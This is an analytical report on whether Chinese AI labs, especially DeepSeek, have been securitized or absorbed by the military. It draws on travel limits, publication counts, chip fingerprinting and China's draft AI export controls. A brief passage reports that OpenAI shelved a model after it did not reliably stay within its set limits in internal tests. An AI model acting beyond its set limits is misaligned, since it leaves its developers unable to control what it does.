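Article 13 stops companies from transferring technology by moving the people who understand it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* cites the rule, together with Bloomberg's report, as evidence that China now governs elite engineers as strategic assets. That seems a fair description of policy, but Article 13 covers technology transfer, and an engineer at a company bound by it can still go on holiday to Thailand. Article 14 leaves the entry and exit of personnel to other laws. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia adds that Order 837 does not create a new approval regime for exports, since it mostly gathers existing duties in one place.

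The investment rules can still lead to an exit ban when combined with Order 841. Suppose a lab opens an office in Singapore and posts ten engineers there to rebuild a system whose export China prohibits. The posting breaches the technology export rules. If the commerce ministry decides that the engineers took part in the breach and may have endangered technological security, it can stop them from leaving China again. Nobody needs to have worked for the army for this to happen, so evidence that an investment rule applies implies only that the state is protecting technology.

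Both regulations also make a company travel rule reported today weaker evidence of a state order than it was in early 2025, when the DeepSeek story appeared. Song and Guan advise technology companies to make foreign trips part of their export-control compliance, with written records and clear limits on what staff may discuss. They name AI as one of the fields that need attention, and recommend a review before an employee joins a foreign competitor. A lab that follows this advice will look secretive even if no official has contacted it.

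### No published rule quite fits the reported list

Bloomberg reported the exit approval requirement in May 2026, before either regulation took effect, so neither can have been its original basis. Among the older laws, the State Secrets Law imposes this kind of restriction, since the staff it covers need permission for each trip. But it covers people because of their posts, whereas Bloomberg's sources said agencies chose people for their importance to the country. The law could still be the basis if agencies first chose the people and then had their posts designated as secret-related.

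Clause 12(5), by contrast, allows officials to choose individuals, but it provides for a ban, not a system of permissions. An agency could get the same effect as a permission system by banning someone from travel and lifting the ban for each approved trip. It might also tell people to ask first without issuing a formal ban, on the assumption that few founders would risk refusing.

The reported extension to spouses and children fits the published law even less well, because Article 45 covers only the employee. Song and Guan write that Order 841 does not automatically extend restrictions to relatives who apply for foreign residence or nationality. Unless the relatives have secret-related posts themselves, the agencies presumably rely on clause 12(5), an unpublished rule or an informal instruction, though this is a guess. Informal pressure can reach people outside a legal category, so being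 on the list doesn't prove that someone has access to state secrets.

Passport custody has yet another legal status. Song and Guan write that when public officials fail to get their employer's approval or to hand back a travel document, it is generally an internal matter. A private company such as High-Flyer has no comparable public role, and China's Passport Law forbids anyone to seize a passport unlawfully. High-Flyer may have relied on its employees' consent, or on an official instruction that none of the sources mentioned.

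### Who else needs permission in China

Most Chinese citizens can travel abroad without asking an employer. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) puts the number of border crossings in 2025 at over 697 million, although this includes foreigners and counts frequent travellers many times. Controls are common for people who work for the state, not only for the scientists and executives Bloomberg mentioned.

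The travel limits also apply to people with no plausible access to strategic technology. In October 2024 the Financial Times reported that local authorities were collecting the passports of more and more schoolteachers and other public employees. The report was based on interviews with more than a dozen public workers and notices from education bureaus in about half a dozen cities. Human Rights Watch described a similar tightening in 2025, which also affected ordinary residents of areas that the authorities associate with online fraud or illegal emigration.

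Nobody has published a count of the people in China who need permission to go abroad. The campaign group Safeguard Defenders estimated in 2023 that tens of thousands of people were subject to exit bans, a narrower measure, at any given time. If only one in a hundred of China's almost 19 million teachers had to hand in a passport, nearly 190,000 people with no connection to military research would face travel restrictions.

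Despite these numbers, a travel limit on a DeepSeek engineer still reveals a good deal about how the state regards that engineer, because government travel limits are unusual for engineers at other private companies, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The same limit on a professor at a state university reveals almost nothing new, since the university may well control staff travel anyway. Some AI researchers hold both kinds of job, so it matters which employer imposed the limit.

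### Taiwan, South Korea and the United States

A government may require exit approval mainly to protect technology, as Taiwan does. Under a 2022 amendment to the law on relations with mainland China, people who work on "national core key technologies" need official approval to visit the mainland if government funding for the work exceeds a set threshold. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the work, and violators face fines of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly US$60,000 to US$300,000). The first list of these technologies, published in December 2023, had 22 entries. Some concerned defence, and others agriculture or the manufacture of advanced chips. A Taiwanese chip engineer may therefore need approval to visit Shanghai even if they have only done commercial research with a public grant.

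The Taiwanese rule is narrower than the reported Chinese one because it covers only one destination and a published list of technologies. It is still the closest parallel, since Taiwan fears that mainland companies will recruit its engineers, much as Beijing fears that American companies will recruit China's.

South Korea has the same worry but interferes less with travel. Under a special act on strategic industries, in force since August 2022, a company that holds a strategic technology can designate key engineers as specialist personnel with their consent, then agree limits with them on moving to foreign competitors. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the government for their entry and exit records, but the engineers do not need permission to leave the country. South Korea's approach suggests that a government can value a technology without requiring exit approval, so China's use of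 exit approval is some evidence of how far Beijing is prepared to go.

In the United States, travel rules depend on access to classified information. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since June 2017, requires people with security clearances to report private foreign travel in advance, and agencies can refuse trips that pose an unacceptable risk. Someone who ignores the rule may lose her clearance, but border officers will not stop her from leaving. About 4.2 million people held or were eligible for a clearance in October 2019. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that a private AI researcher in a Western country is ordinarily free to leave for a better job, even if she works close to the frontier.

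A travel rule would therefore be stronger evidence of access to government secrets at an American lab than at a Chinese one. If engineers at a private American lab began reporting their holidays to a government security office, they would most likely have received security clearances, perhaps to work on an intelligence project or only to hear classified briefings about foreign hackers. In China, a private engineer could face a stricter rule without having access to any government secrets.

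Proof that a government agency imposed exit approval on staff at a private Chinese lab is a fairly specific sign of securitization, but not of military absorption. Suppose every absorbed lab had such limits, and so did half of the prominent labs that do no military work. The likelihood ratio would be 2, which would raise a 5 per cent suspicion of absorption to just under 10 per cent. The true share among labs without military work is unknown. But Beijing chooses whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, so the share among the most prominent labs could easily be higher than half, which would make the ratio lower.

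## How to tell whether a lab has gone quiet

Outsiders can track a lab's publications themselves. They learn which staff face travel restrictions only when someone talks to a reporter. If a state had moved a lab's best people to secret work, their papers and models should eventually become scarcer or less detailed. Travel restrictions followed by such a change would therefore be stronger evidence of securitization than travel restrictions alone.

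A lab has gone quiet when it discloses measurably less than it used to. News coverage is a poor guide because reporters cover launches and mostly ignore the papers in between. In the year before it launched its V4 models in April 2026, DeepSeek released new model weights several times and published an article in *Nature*. Yet Business Today's *Can DeepSeek's Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia's $5 trillion dominance?*, about the launch, links to a headline on the company's return after a "year-long silence".

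### A measuring procedure

1. Choose the channels and decide what counts as one item. The useful channels are papers, technical reports, open weights, code, named authors, conference talks and disclosed training compute. Without a counting rule, an analyst can get almost any answer. In February 2025, for example, DeepSeek held an "Open Source Week" in which it released code day after day, and this could count as one release or as half a dozen.
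2. Fix a baseline period that ends before the state measure. It should last at least a year because labs release work in bursts.
3. Convert the counts to yearly rates, then check the content against a list: model size, training data, chips, computing hours, cost, authors. A lab can publish as many reports as before and put less in them.
4. Repeat the count for peer labs. If a lab's rate goes from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and its peers' rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the relative change is $(a_1/a_0)/(p_1/p_0)$. When everyone's output halves, this ratio is 1, and the cause probably lies in the industry, not in the lab.
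5. Check the timing. Researchers mostly finish a paper months before it appears, so a state measure should take perhaps half a year to show up in the count. A fall that began before the measure needs another explanation.

An analyst can also miss publications by looking in the wrong place. DeepSeek put the V4 report online with the models in April 2026, but it seems to have reached the main preprint server only in June, so a search of that server in May would have missed the company's most important paper of the year. Checking the reference lists of other groups' papers can help find such work. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for instance, cites V4 at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) cites material from Open Source Week that DeepSeek published only as code repositories.

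### DeepSeek before and after March 2025

The Information reported DeepSeek's travel limits on 14 March 2025. The baseline below is the year before that date, and the later period is the almost 21 months from then to 3 December 2026. The first row counts only reports that introduced a new general-purpose language model, and the second also counts reports that updated such models.

| Channel | Year before 14 March 2025 | 14 March 2025 to 3 December 2026 |
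|---|---|---|
| Main model reports | 3: V2 (May 2024), V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025) | 3: V3.2 (December 2025), V4 (April 2026), V4.1-Flash (September 2026) |
| Open weights | 6: V2, its June update, V2.5, its December update, V3, R1 | At least 9: V3-0324, R1-0528, V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp, V3.2, V4, V4.1-Flash, V4.1 Flash 1017 |
| Large code releases | Open Source Week (February 2025) | DeepInfer (October 2026) and its version for Huawei chips (December 2026) |
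| Named authors | Full lists | Full lists, with nearly 300 research and engineering names for V4 |
| Training chips and cost | Given for V3 | Given for R1 in *Nature* (September 2025), missing for V4 |
| Public appearances | Few | Apparently fewer |

DeepSeek's output did not clearly fall after the passport restrictions. Its rate of main reports dropped from 3 a year to about 1.7, but the counts are very small. At the old rate, DeepSeek would have been expected to publish about five reports in the later period, and it published three. If reports arrive at random, a lab whose rate had not changed would publish three or fewer about a quarter of the time. DeepSeek's releases of weights barely slowed, from six a year to a little over five.

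The main-report count can't rule out a real slowdown either, since we would also expect three reports if DeepSeek's rate had roughly halved. The weight releases make such a slowdown less likely, because at half the old rate there would be only about a one-in-twelve chance of nine or more releases. That figure is rough because DeepSeek sometimes released two updates within days of each other.

In November 2025, an analyst who counted only main reports would have found none since the restrictions, and might well have concluded that DeepSeek had gone quiet. Chinese journalists later reported more ordinary reasons for the gap. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, which translates their reporting, quotes the news outlet 36Kr on a serious training failure in mid-2025, while the company was adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. Insiders also described disagreements with Liang Wenfeng over the direction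 of training, and said a shortage of computing power and cash led the company to postpone image generation.

The pressure to use Huawei chips was partly political. ChinaTalk's writers think DeepSeek faced more pressure than any other lab to prove that Chinese hardware works, and that this probably led to the failed run. If they are right, the state influenced DeepSeek's work and slowed its releases without making anything secret. An analyst could easily mistake that delay for the effect of a gag order.

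The content of the publications is also evidence against a deliberate clampdown. The *Nature* article of 17 September 2025 came six months after the travel story. It was a fuller, peer-reviewed version of the January paper on R1, so it hardly counts as new research, but to publish it the company had to answer referees' questions and disclose details it had left out in January.

At New Year 2026, DeepSeek published manifold-constrained hyper-connections, a method for making the training of large models more stable. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Touts New Training Method as China Pushes AI Efficiency* (2026), the paper had 19 authors, with Liang listed last, and similar papers had foreshadowed major models before. DeepSeek's next flagship, V4, used the method, so competitors had almost four months to study an important part of the model before it came out. A lab under orders to protect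 its methods would be very unlikely to publish one that early.

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, gives the number of layers, the learning rates, the batch sizes and much else that another lab would need to build something similar. DeepSeek also disclosed that the models' error rate sometimes shot up during training, and described two tricks its engineers found to prevent this. The engineers admitted they did not fully understand why the tricks worked and said they were sharing them so that others could investigate.

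The DeepSeek V4 report also lists its authors. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) counted nearly 300 people in research and engineering, ten of them marked as having left. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also listed staff in data annotation, business and compliance. These lists give foreign recruiters the names of DeepSeek's engineers, which is strange if the travel limits are meant to keep recruiters away from them.

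Code releases continued into the last weeks of the period. In October 2026 DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026) quotes a named engineer, Gao Xi, on the reasons. In December the company added the version that runs on Huawei chips. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), cites an expert who said that some components of the full online service were still not public, including those that balance the load between machines.

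A state measure can also push the count up. Beijing's draft export controls appeared on 16 October. ChinaTalk (2026) points out that the draft exempts technology that is already public, so labs have a reason to release powerful models before the rules become final. V4.1 Flash 1017 and DeepInfer came out within four days, too soon for the draft to have caused either release. But a burst of publications in the following months could be a response to the draft, so it would be weak evidence that Beijing favoured openness.

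### Public appearances

DeepSeek's staff seem to have appeared less in public, although the evidence is thin. Liang met China's premier in January 2025 and Xi Jinping in February, and has since stayed largely out of sight. In November 2025 one of his senior researchers, Chen Deli, spoke at a conference in Wuzhen. The town is in Zhejiang, the company's home province, so we can't infer from the trip whether staff could travel abroad.

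There is hardly any baseline for judging whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has become less public. Before January 2025, few people outside the industry had heard of the company, and he was known mainly from a couple of long interviews with a Chinese media outlet. He may simply have gone on avoiding publicity, as he did before he was famous.

Conference talks abroad would be a better test if visa problems didn't also keep researchers away. American visas have become so hard to get that NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, opened a second venue in Mexico City in 2025, partly for researchers who could not enter the United States. If a Chinese engineer misses a conference in San Diego, the reason may be a visa problem rather than a travel restriction imposed by her own government.

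An analyst can separate visa problems from travel restrictions by comparing attendance at conferences in different countries. Chinese citizens have been able to visit Singapore without a visa since February 2024, and ICLR, another large AI conference, was held there in April 2025. If DeepSeek's authors stayed away from both Singapore and San Diego, visas would not explain their absence. If they went to Singapore, the travel restrictions can't have been very strict. Nobody seems to have published a count of their attendance by location.

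### What DeepSeek stopped disclosing

The clearest reduction in DeepSeek's disclosures concerns hardware. In the V3 report of December 2024, DeepSeek named its chip, Nvidia's H800, and reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which it valued at about $5.6 million. In *Nature*, it disclosed that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000 on 512 H800s. For V4, it gave neither the cost nor the chip-hours, and Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here* notes that it did not say which processors it had used for training, although Huawei confirmed that its own chips could run the finished model.

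Outsiders can still estimate the amount of computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token of text for each parameter that is active at a time. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the summary in *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?* (2025), and V4-Pro had 49 billion and 33 trillion. That gives:

$$\text{V3: } 6 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 14.8\times10^{12} \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$$

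$$\text{V4-Pro: } 6 \times 49\times10^{9} \times 33\times10^{12} \approx 9.7\times10^{24}$$

Training V4-Pro took roughly three times as much computation as training V3. DeepSeek published enough information to calculate this but did not disclose what hardware it used.

The chips it used are probably the reason. In November 2026, Will DePue analysed published model weights for Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Traces of a model's initial parameter values survive training. DePue recovered these traces and searched for the hardware and settings that reproduced them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. The same companies' earlier models matched the older Hopper generation. He confirmed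 the match for V4-Flash on a physical Blackwell chip.

The fingerprint shows how the weights were created, which suggests but doesn't prove that Blackwell chips did the training. It also contradicts ChinaTalk's view in April that DeepSeek was stuck with Hopper chips. But if DePue is right, DeepSeek had an obvious non-military reason to leave the hardware out of its report. Another non-military reason may be that it preferred not to advertise its dependence on Nvidia while Beijing wanted a success for Huawei.

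The timing also fits these motives better than it fits the travel restriction. DeepSeek was still disclosing its chips and costs six months after the passport story, but stopped when it released a model that may have used banned hardware.

DeepSeek has never given much detail about its training data, so the lack of detail in its V4 report should not count as a reduction in openness. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* describes that report as vague about its sources, and DeepSeek's model card mentions only public information from the internet and licensed data. The V3 report was no more specific. Labs that publish their weights commonly withhold their data and training code.

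### Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

Compared with its Chinese peers, DeepSeek has remained open. DT Next's *AI Hegemony* reported that Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2.6 model openly days before DeepSeek's V4. The weights of K3, the larger successor to K2.6, were public by the time DePue examined them. Z.ai published GLM-5.1. In its V4 report, DeepSeek names K2.6 and GLM-5.1 as the leading open models it measured itself against.

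Alibaba has been more selective. It has published the weights of many smaller Qwen models, but in September 2025 it withheld those of its flagship, Qwen3-Max, and sold access to the model instead. Eight months later, in May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some Alibaba staff needed approval to leave the country. Because Alibaba withheld its best model before this reported state measure, the measure cannot have been the cause.

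In April 2026, ChinaTalk described V4 as an exception to Chinese labs' recent move away from open release, which it attributed to financial pressure. A company that gives away its best model has to earn income some other way, and Chinese labs have far less investor funding than American ones. DeepSeek began seeking outside funding that month. If it needs revenue to satisfy new shareholders, it may close its next flagship model for the same reason Alibaba did.

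The comparison is rough because the four companies release different things, and by 2026 at least two of them had staff under travel limits. Still, there is no sign that DeepSeek, the lab with the earliest reported restriction, became less open relative to the others, and there is slight evidence that it became more open.

### American labs

American companies began disclosing less about their models well before anyone reported Chinese travel limits, and no state ordered them to. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute and data out of its GPT-4 report in March 2023, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had already gone quiet by the standard of DeepSeek's V4 report, which came out three years later.

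Google DeepMind, which had a strong tradition of publishing, also became more restrictive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made papers harder to get approved. It wanted to keep competitors from using its results. An outsider who saw only that it was publishing fewer papers could have taken this as a sign of government work.

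University researchers led from Stanford compile a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the December 2025 edition, they scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses its training data, its computing power and how people use its model. They used what the companies submitted and gathered public information on those that did not take part. The average score was 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

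Part of the fall comes from changes in the test, because the researchers added new indicators and scored some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, for the first time. But they found the companies especially secretive about training data and compute, which V4's report also omits, so a lab that leaves these out is behaving like most of its industry.

Fear of spies gives companies another reason to be discreet. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of planting an audio recorder in one of the company's executive conference rooms. Asianet Newsable reported that Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake American companies. He did not call it state-sponsored. A company that has found such a device may well share less among staff and say less in public, whoever was listening.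 According to the complaint, executives also used the room to discuss government engagements, so the same precautions would hide any government work.

Some of the most conspicuous withholding has been for safety reasons, including Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

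In two of these cases the company announced what it was withholding and why, unlike a lab that wants to hide a project. A government could still be using what was withheld, though. An intelligence service would be especially interested in the hacking functions that OpenAI kept from the public. Knowing who the testers are would reveal far more than knowing that a list of them exists.

### Chip shortages after November 2026

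New American limits on Chinese labs' access to computing power will complicate any repeat of the count in 2027. In November 2026 Washington announced that data centres would need an American licence to rent computing power above a certain threshold to Chinese clients. Chinese labs had turned to foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia, because they could not buy the best chips themselves. AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, as saying that the American measures together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term.

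Fewer or later models from DeepSeek in 2027 would be hard to attribute to secrecy, because a chip shortage or a switch to Huawei hardware could also explain them. When DeepSeek launched V4, it warned that a shortage of high-end compute was limiting the Pro model's service, and said it expected Huawei to ease the shortage later in the year. According to AFP, DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei hardware. Insiders blamed a similar move for delays in 2025.

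Comparing a lab with its peers can help distinguish a chip shortage from secrecy, because a shortage should hurt every Chinese lab that depends on rented Nvidia chips. A lab without enough chips trains fewer large models, but its researchers can still publish papers about small experiments under their own names. The hyper-connections paper, for example, reported tests on models of 3 to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion. If a lab stopped publishing even this kind of work, or removed its authors' names, the change would need a different explanation.

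### Work that never reaches the count

A lab can publish steadily and still run a secret project. Suppose DeepSeek moved 30 of its roughly 300 researchers and engineers to military work and its output fell by a tenth. The expected number of main reports in the later period would fall from about five to between four and five, a difference too small to detect by counting. The procedure is worst at finding the case that would most worry someone looking for military absorption, which is a small team with an unreleased model.

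GPT-6.1 Astra shows how little outsiders may know about a lab's internal models. OpenAI had already built and tested it when the public learned from a newspaper that its release had been called off. DeepSeek might have a similar model that nobody has mentioned.

Comparing a lab's published models with those of similar labs gives a little indirect evidence of whether it is holding back better ones. If DeepSeek were keeping a far better model for the state, its public ones might fall behind. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, found DeepSeek's V4 "basically neck-and-neck" with Moonshot's latest model, so there was no such gap in April 2026. V4 trailed the best American models, by three to six months according to DeepSeek and by more according to ChinaTalk, but limited access to chips is enough to explain that.

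Knowing how many chips a lab has would help more, since an analyst could compare its capacity with the needs of its published models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that governments can probably see much of each other's AI projects at present because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. However, DeepSeek's reports no longer describe its hardware. Even full disclosure of hardware would leave large gaps. V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would have occupied its 2,048 chips for about 57 days, and the report does not cover how the chips were used for the rest of the year.

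The author lists are a better place to look, because an analyst can take everyone named on V3.2, check who is missing from later reports, and search for where they went. TechNode, citing a Chinese newspaper, reported that at least five core researchers had left DeepSeek since mid-2025. Other journalists traced departures to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, all in China's private sector. If several senior engineers vanished from the lists with no known new employer, or turned up at a military institute, that would deserve much more attention than a year with few papers.

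## Chinese security reviews and export controls on AI firms

Besides restricting engineers' travel, a state that wants to keep a lab's technology at home can control who may invest in the lab, who may buy it and which models it may send abroad. Since early 2025 Chinese authorities have imposed or proposed all three controls. The known reviewers, all civilian, are a provincial government, the national planning agency, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology.

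### Investors at DeepSeek and the sale of Manus

Two people told The Information in March 2025 that Zhejiang officials were screening potential DeepSeek investors before any meeting with the company's leaders. Neither person was among the publication's three sources for the travel limits. The officials were deciding who could talk to the leaders, rather than reviewing a finished deal.

An investor considering a large stake will ask how the models work and what they cost to train. A provincial government that wanted to protect its most famous start-up would therefore want to know who the potential investors were, whether or not the company did any military work. Officials could still use screening to direct the company if they steered shares towards state funds. DeepSeek began seeking outside money in April 2026, and the names of its new shareholders would be better evidence of such steering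 than the screening itself.

The central government reviewed Meta's December 2025 agreement to buy Manus, which makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. According to ChinaTalk, the Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal first, and then the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, led a security review that ended in the deal's reversal. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, values the purchase at US$2 billion and dates the commission's order to April, the month after news of the founders' exit bans.

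An economic planning agency, not an intelligence service, ran the security review of Manus, and its order concerned ownership. The state blocked a private sale on security grounds even though the company had already moved to Singapore. This is strong evidence of securitization but hardly any evidence of military absorption, since Manus was reportedly going back to being an independent start-up.

### The talks of summer 2026

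In the weeks before early July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry led meetings with large technology companies about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Alibaba, Z.ai and TikTok's owner ByteDance attended, as did officials from the planning agency. None of them answered Reuters' questions.

The more dramatic details have fewer sources. Two of the three people said the limits might cover open models as well as closed ones. Only one said that officials had discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and had brought up new limits on who may fund AI start-ups.

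Reuters did not report that officials had already inspected the unreleased models, though the mention of them could suggest it. Two sources said the restrictions might apply only to future models. Such a rule has to concern unreleased models, because nobody can recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

Two of the sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. This is the most militarily relevant part of the report, because a government with that fear has reason to want a similar model. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has publicly called for one. But he sells security software to the government, and his appeal does not show that any lab has been asked to build one.

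Reuters also described a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, whose proposals appeared in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The experts suggested that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would either not be released or be available only to domestic users. The draft the ministries published in October was milder.

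### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries published Announcement 48, a draft revision of China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. They proposed 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. According to the Commerce Ministry's questions and answers (2026), 14 are prohibitions and 26 are restrictions, for which exporters need a licence. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries.

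According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited AI technologies include certain systems for detecting deepfakes and AI that writes malicious code and disguises it from defenders. They also include models trained on what Chinese rules call "core data", and high-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Companies would need licences to export the core technology of the largest models, AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities, some chip designs and the software that coordinates clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The licence list also includes some translation technology for China's minority languages.

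The ban on exporting agents for defence systems is the most relevant to military absorption. A lab that admitted to having such an agent might have built it for the army, but it might also have built it for a ministry or a power company. The entry describes a type of software and does not name its makers.

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately, so since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company must register if it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add further cases.

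ChinaTalk found no earlier case in which a revision of the catalogue came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. It also thinks the rule on foreign control turns the Manus case into a general requirement. If the final catalogue keeps that rule, the government could use export controls to stop a similar sale, without relying on its powers over investment.

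On the registration form, exporters give the recipient, the technology, its end use and, according to ChinaTalk, its secrecy grade. If a lab entered a grade, the form would show that its technology was a state secret, which would be valuable evidence of securitization if outsiders could see it. The presence of the question proves little, because makers of solar panels and gene therapies use the same form and Chinese law recognises economic and scientific secrets as well as military ones.

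Public comments closed on 15 November. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis of 17 November and Akin's of 20 November still deal with the October draft. The ministries may since have adopted a final version, so it is worth checking for one before relying on the draft's bans, licences or thresholds.

### What labs could still send abroad

The Commerce Ministry's test for AI models is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreign customers who query a model through an application programming interface (API) receive answers but not the weights, so the ministry does not count API access as a technology export. The table shows how the draft would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad.

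| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model to foreign customers through an API, app or website | No export control |
| Installs a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export control |
| Shares technology that is already public through open release or academic papers | No export control |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
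| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Licence required |

The ministry says companies with an automatic licence can export more or less as soon as they file. Akin cautions that the authorities have not released all the details, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as in force.

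DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered within six days of the announcement. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* dates the state broadcaster's post about their registration to 22 October. The broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system works, and registering is easier than getting a licence. Still, six days would leave officials little time to examine a model for military uses, unless they had seen it earlier.

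Labs can also avoid the controls through the exemption for public technology. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, the weights are exempt, although unpublished training code is still controlled. The ministry's proposal would thus make open release one of the easiest ways to export a model, which suggests that the ministry is not trying to reserve the best models for the army.

### Which models the thresholds catch

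The restriction on the largest models covers their weights, source code and architecture, as well as methods for training them and running them faster. It applies to any model that was trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, suggests that a model of 2 trillion parameters must also have been trained on "important data", a category of sensitive information. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat the data rule as a separate entry, so a model can be restricted for its size alone.

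The computing threshold currently has no effect on released models. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, which put the largest Chinese training runs at about $2\times10^{25}$ operations:

$$\frac{2\times10^{25}}{10^{26}} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took only about a tenth of the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. The same model would have reached the threshold with about 340 trillion tokens of text instead of 33 trillion. President Biden's 2023 executive order and a California law also use $10^{26}$, so the ministries probably borrowed the figure, and it is little evidence of what they think Chinese labs can do.

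The size threshold catches four models, according to ChinaTalk's reading of Epoch's data: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The last name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Alibaba's training data may differ from DeepSeek's, but if it also used 33 trillion tokens, the training took about

$$6 \times 95\times10^{9} \times 33\times10^{12} \approx 1.9\times10^{25}$$

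operations. The model would then exceed the size threshold by a fifth while using less than a fifth of the computation in the other test. This is possible because Chinese labs, which are short of chips, often build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The size test suits such models better, but a lab can also avoid it by designing a model just under 2 trillion parameters.

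When ChinaTalk published its article in October, DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models above the size threshold. V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk expects these companies' next releases to exceed the threshold. Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The top-ten test could cover the models that the other two tests miss. It applies at the time of export and uses rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms. The criteria include overall performance, specialised abilities, global usage, safety and training efficiency, but the draft does not name a ranking. A cheap, popular model could qualify on usage even if a dozen others were more capable. A model could also drop out of the top ten between completion and export.

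DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered even though neither company had a model on the list of four. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether the draft covers a technology. The two companies may have expected to meet the top-ten test, found that another entry applied, or registered as a precaution.

The controls can no longer restrict some of the models above the thresholds. The weights of Kimi K3, for example, are already public, so the draft would mainly affect Moonshot's unpublished code and future models.

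None of the three tests measures military use. A lab with a leading model would need a licence whether or not it worked for the army, so the requirement doesn't show which labs do military work. A model built for the Chinese army might never go through export control, because it would normally stay in China.

### Keeping technology or preparing to direct it

Chinese officials say the proposed export controls are meant to prevent misuse while supporting openness. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, cites a warning from the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson that malicious groups could use AI-written code to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The ministry also presents the revision as routine, but Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that it was "more than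 routine maintenance" because Beijing had chosen industries where China holds a growing edge.

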